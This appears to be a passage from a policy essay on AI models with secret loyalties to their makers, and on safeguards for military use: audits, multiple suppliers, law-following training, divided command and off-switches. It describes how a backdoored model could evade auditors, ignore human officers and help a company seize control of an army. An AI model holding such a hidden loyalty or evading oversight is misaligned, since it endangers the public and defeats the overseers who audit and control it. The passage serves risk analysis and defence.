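*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) points out that auditors have an advantage because a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary. If an army suspected a company, it could first test for loyalty to the chief executive, founders and largest shareholders. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that narrowing the search this way would help, but not nearly enough. None of these studies tested the software that flies a weapon, and a company with a large lead could hide an aim by using better AI than its auditors had.

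### What the safeguards would cost

Since audits can fail, Forethought also wants armies to buy autonomous weapons from several makers, so that no single maker could take over the force. The makers would also need to use AI from different companies, because one company supplying them all could corrupt every weapon. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that the tools for checking a model should not come from the company that made it.

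The Pentagon already buys models from several companies, and it gives up little quality by doing so while the models are about equally good. If one company were far ahead, an army that kept several suppliers would have to accept some worse weapons, perhaps in the middle of an arms race. Splitting the work equally among three companies would also still leave each with a third of the machines, and human coup plotters have succeeded with a tenth of an army. Safety would depend on whether the other two-thirds could fight back, and on whether their commanders realised in time that they should.

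Better audits would need access to the model's internals, its training data, the code behind both, and records of who changed what. Forethought also proposes that different teams control different stages of development, that several people review all the code, and that companies store a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that later tampering can be detected. These measures slow research, and auditors with so much access could leak valuable secrets. The measures would also have to restrain the chief executive, who can usually overrule the security staff. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that companies will pay for enough of this on their own. They want intelligence agencies to test the companies' security, and private firms supervised by the government to try to corrupt leading models as a test.

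Cotra would require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them differently. These controls matter most against secret loyalties, because an executive who can change the training can remove a model's obedience to the law. Planting a secret loyalty may be legal, so Forethought proposes that models also refuse to help with it. But researchers such as Lamerton and Roger plant loyalties to learn how to find them, and a model that always refused would hinder their work.

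Armies may dislike autonomous weapons that obey the law, because such weapons would sometimes have to refuse an order that a general insisted was legal. Military AI today follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. The D.C. Circuit's majority has already treated a model that might stop working as a security risk. Someone would also have to decide what the law meant, and if the weapons accepted any ruling from a particular committee, that committee could use them to stage a coup. Forethought suggests a simpler rule, that autonomous weapons never fire on the country's own citizens and only human soldiers deal with rebellions. This rule would do little to weaken the military in a foreign war.

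Divided command is better protection against a president or general than against a company. Forethought suggests giving many junior officers a few autonomous weapons each, or requiring several people to approve orders to a large group of weapons. Either would make it harder for one person to misuse the army openly, but would also slow the army down. Weapons run by an AI secretly loyal to the company would ignore the officers. An off-switch that did not depend on the AI would still work against them, unless the AI had designed the switch. But an enemy who learned how to use the switch could disarm the army during a war.

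Cotra also proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. Armies, rivals and auditors would then have AI as capable as the company's own, which would help them find flaws and hidden aims. The rule would also spread dangerous abilities, and if the model already had a secret loyalty, the rule could spread that to every buyer. The rule therefore requires good audits first, and somebody must check that the model on sale is the one the company uses internally.

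### What partnership gives each side

A company that supplies an army probably gets closer to weapons than it could by building its own, because the army has already bought, tested and deployed them. But supplying the army lets the government examine the company's product, keep copies and look for another supplier.

In 2026, partnership with the military mainly constrains the company. Anthropic could not alter the copies of Claude that the Pentagon held, and it lost its place as a supplier within months of a dispute. An executive who wanted to gain control this way would have to train a hidden loyalty into a model without colleagues noticing, get the model past auditors, and then wait for the army to automate its weapons. During each year of waiting, someone could discover the loyalty or a rival could replace the model.

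Partnership with the army would become a step towards independent power if the army automated its weapons and only one company's AI was good enough to design or inspect them. This could happen without anyone planning it, because the company would sell the best product, the army would sensibly buy it, and the other suppliers would fall behind. The government can demand access for auditors and a second supplier while it still has other companies to buy from, but once it depends on one company, that company can refuse these demands.
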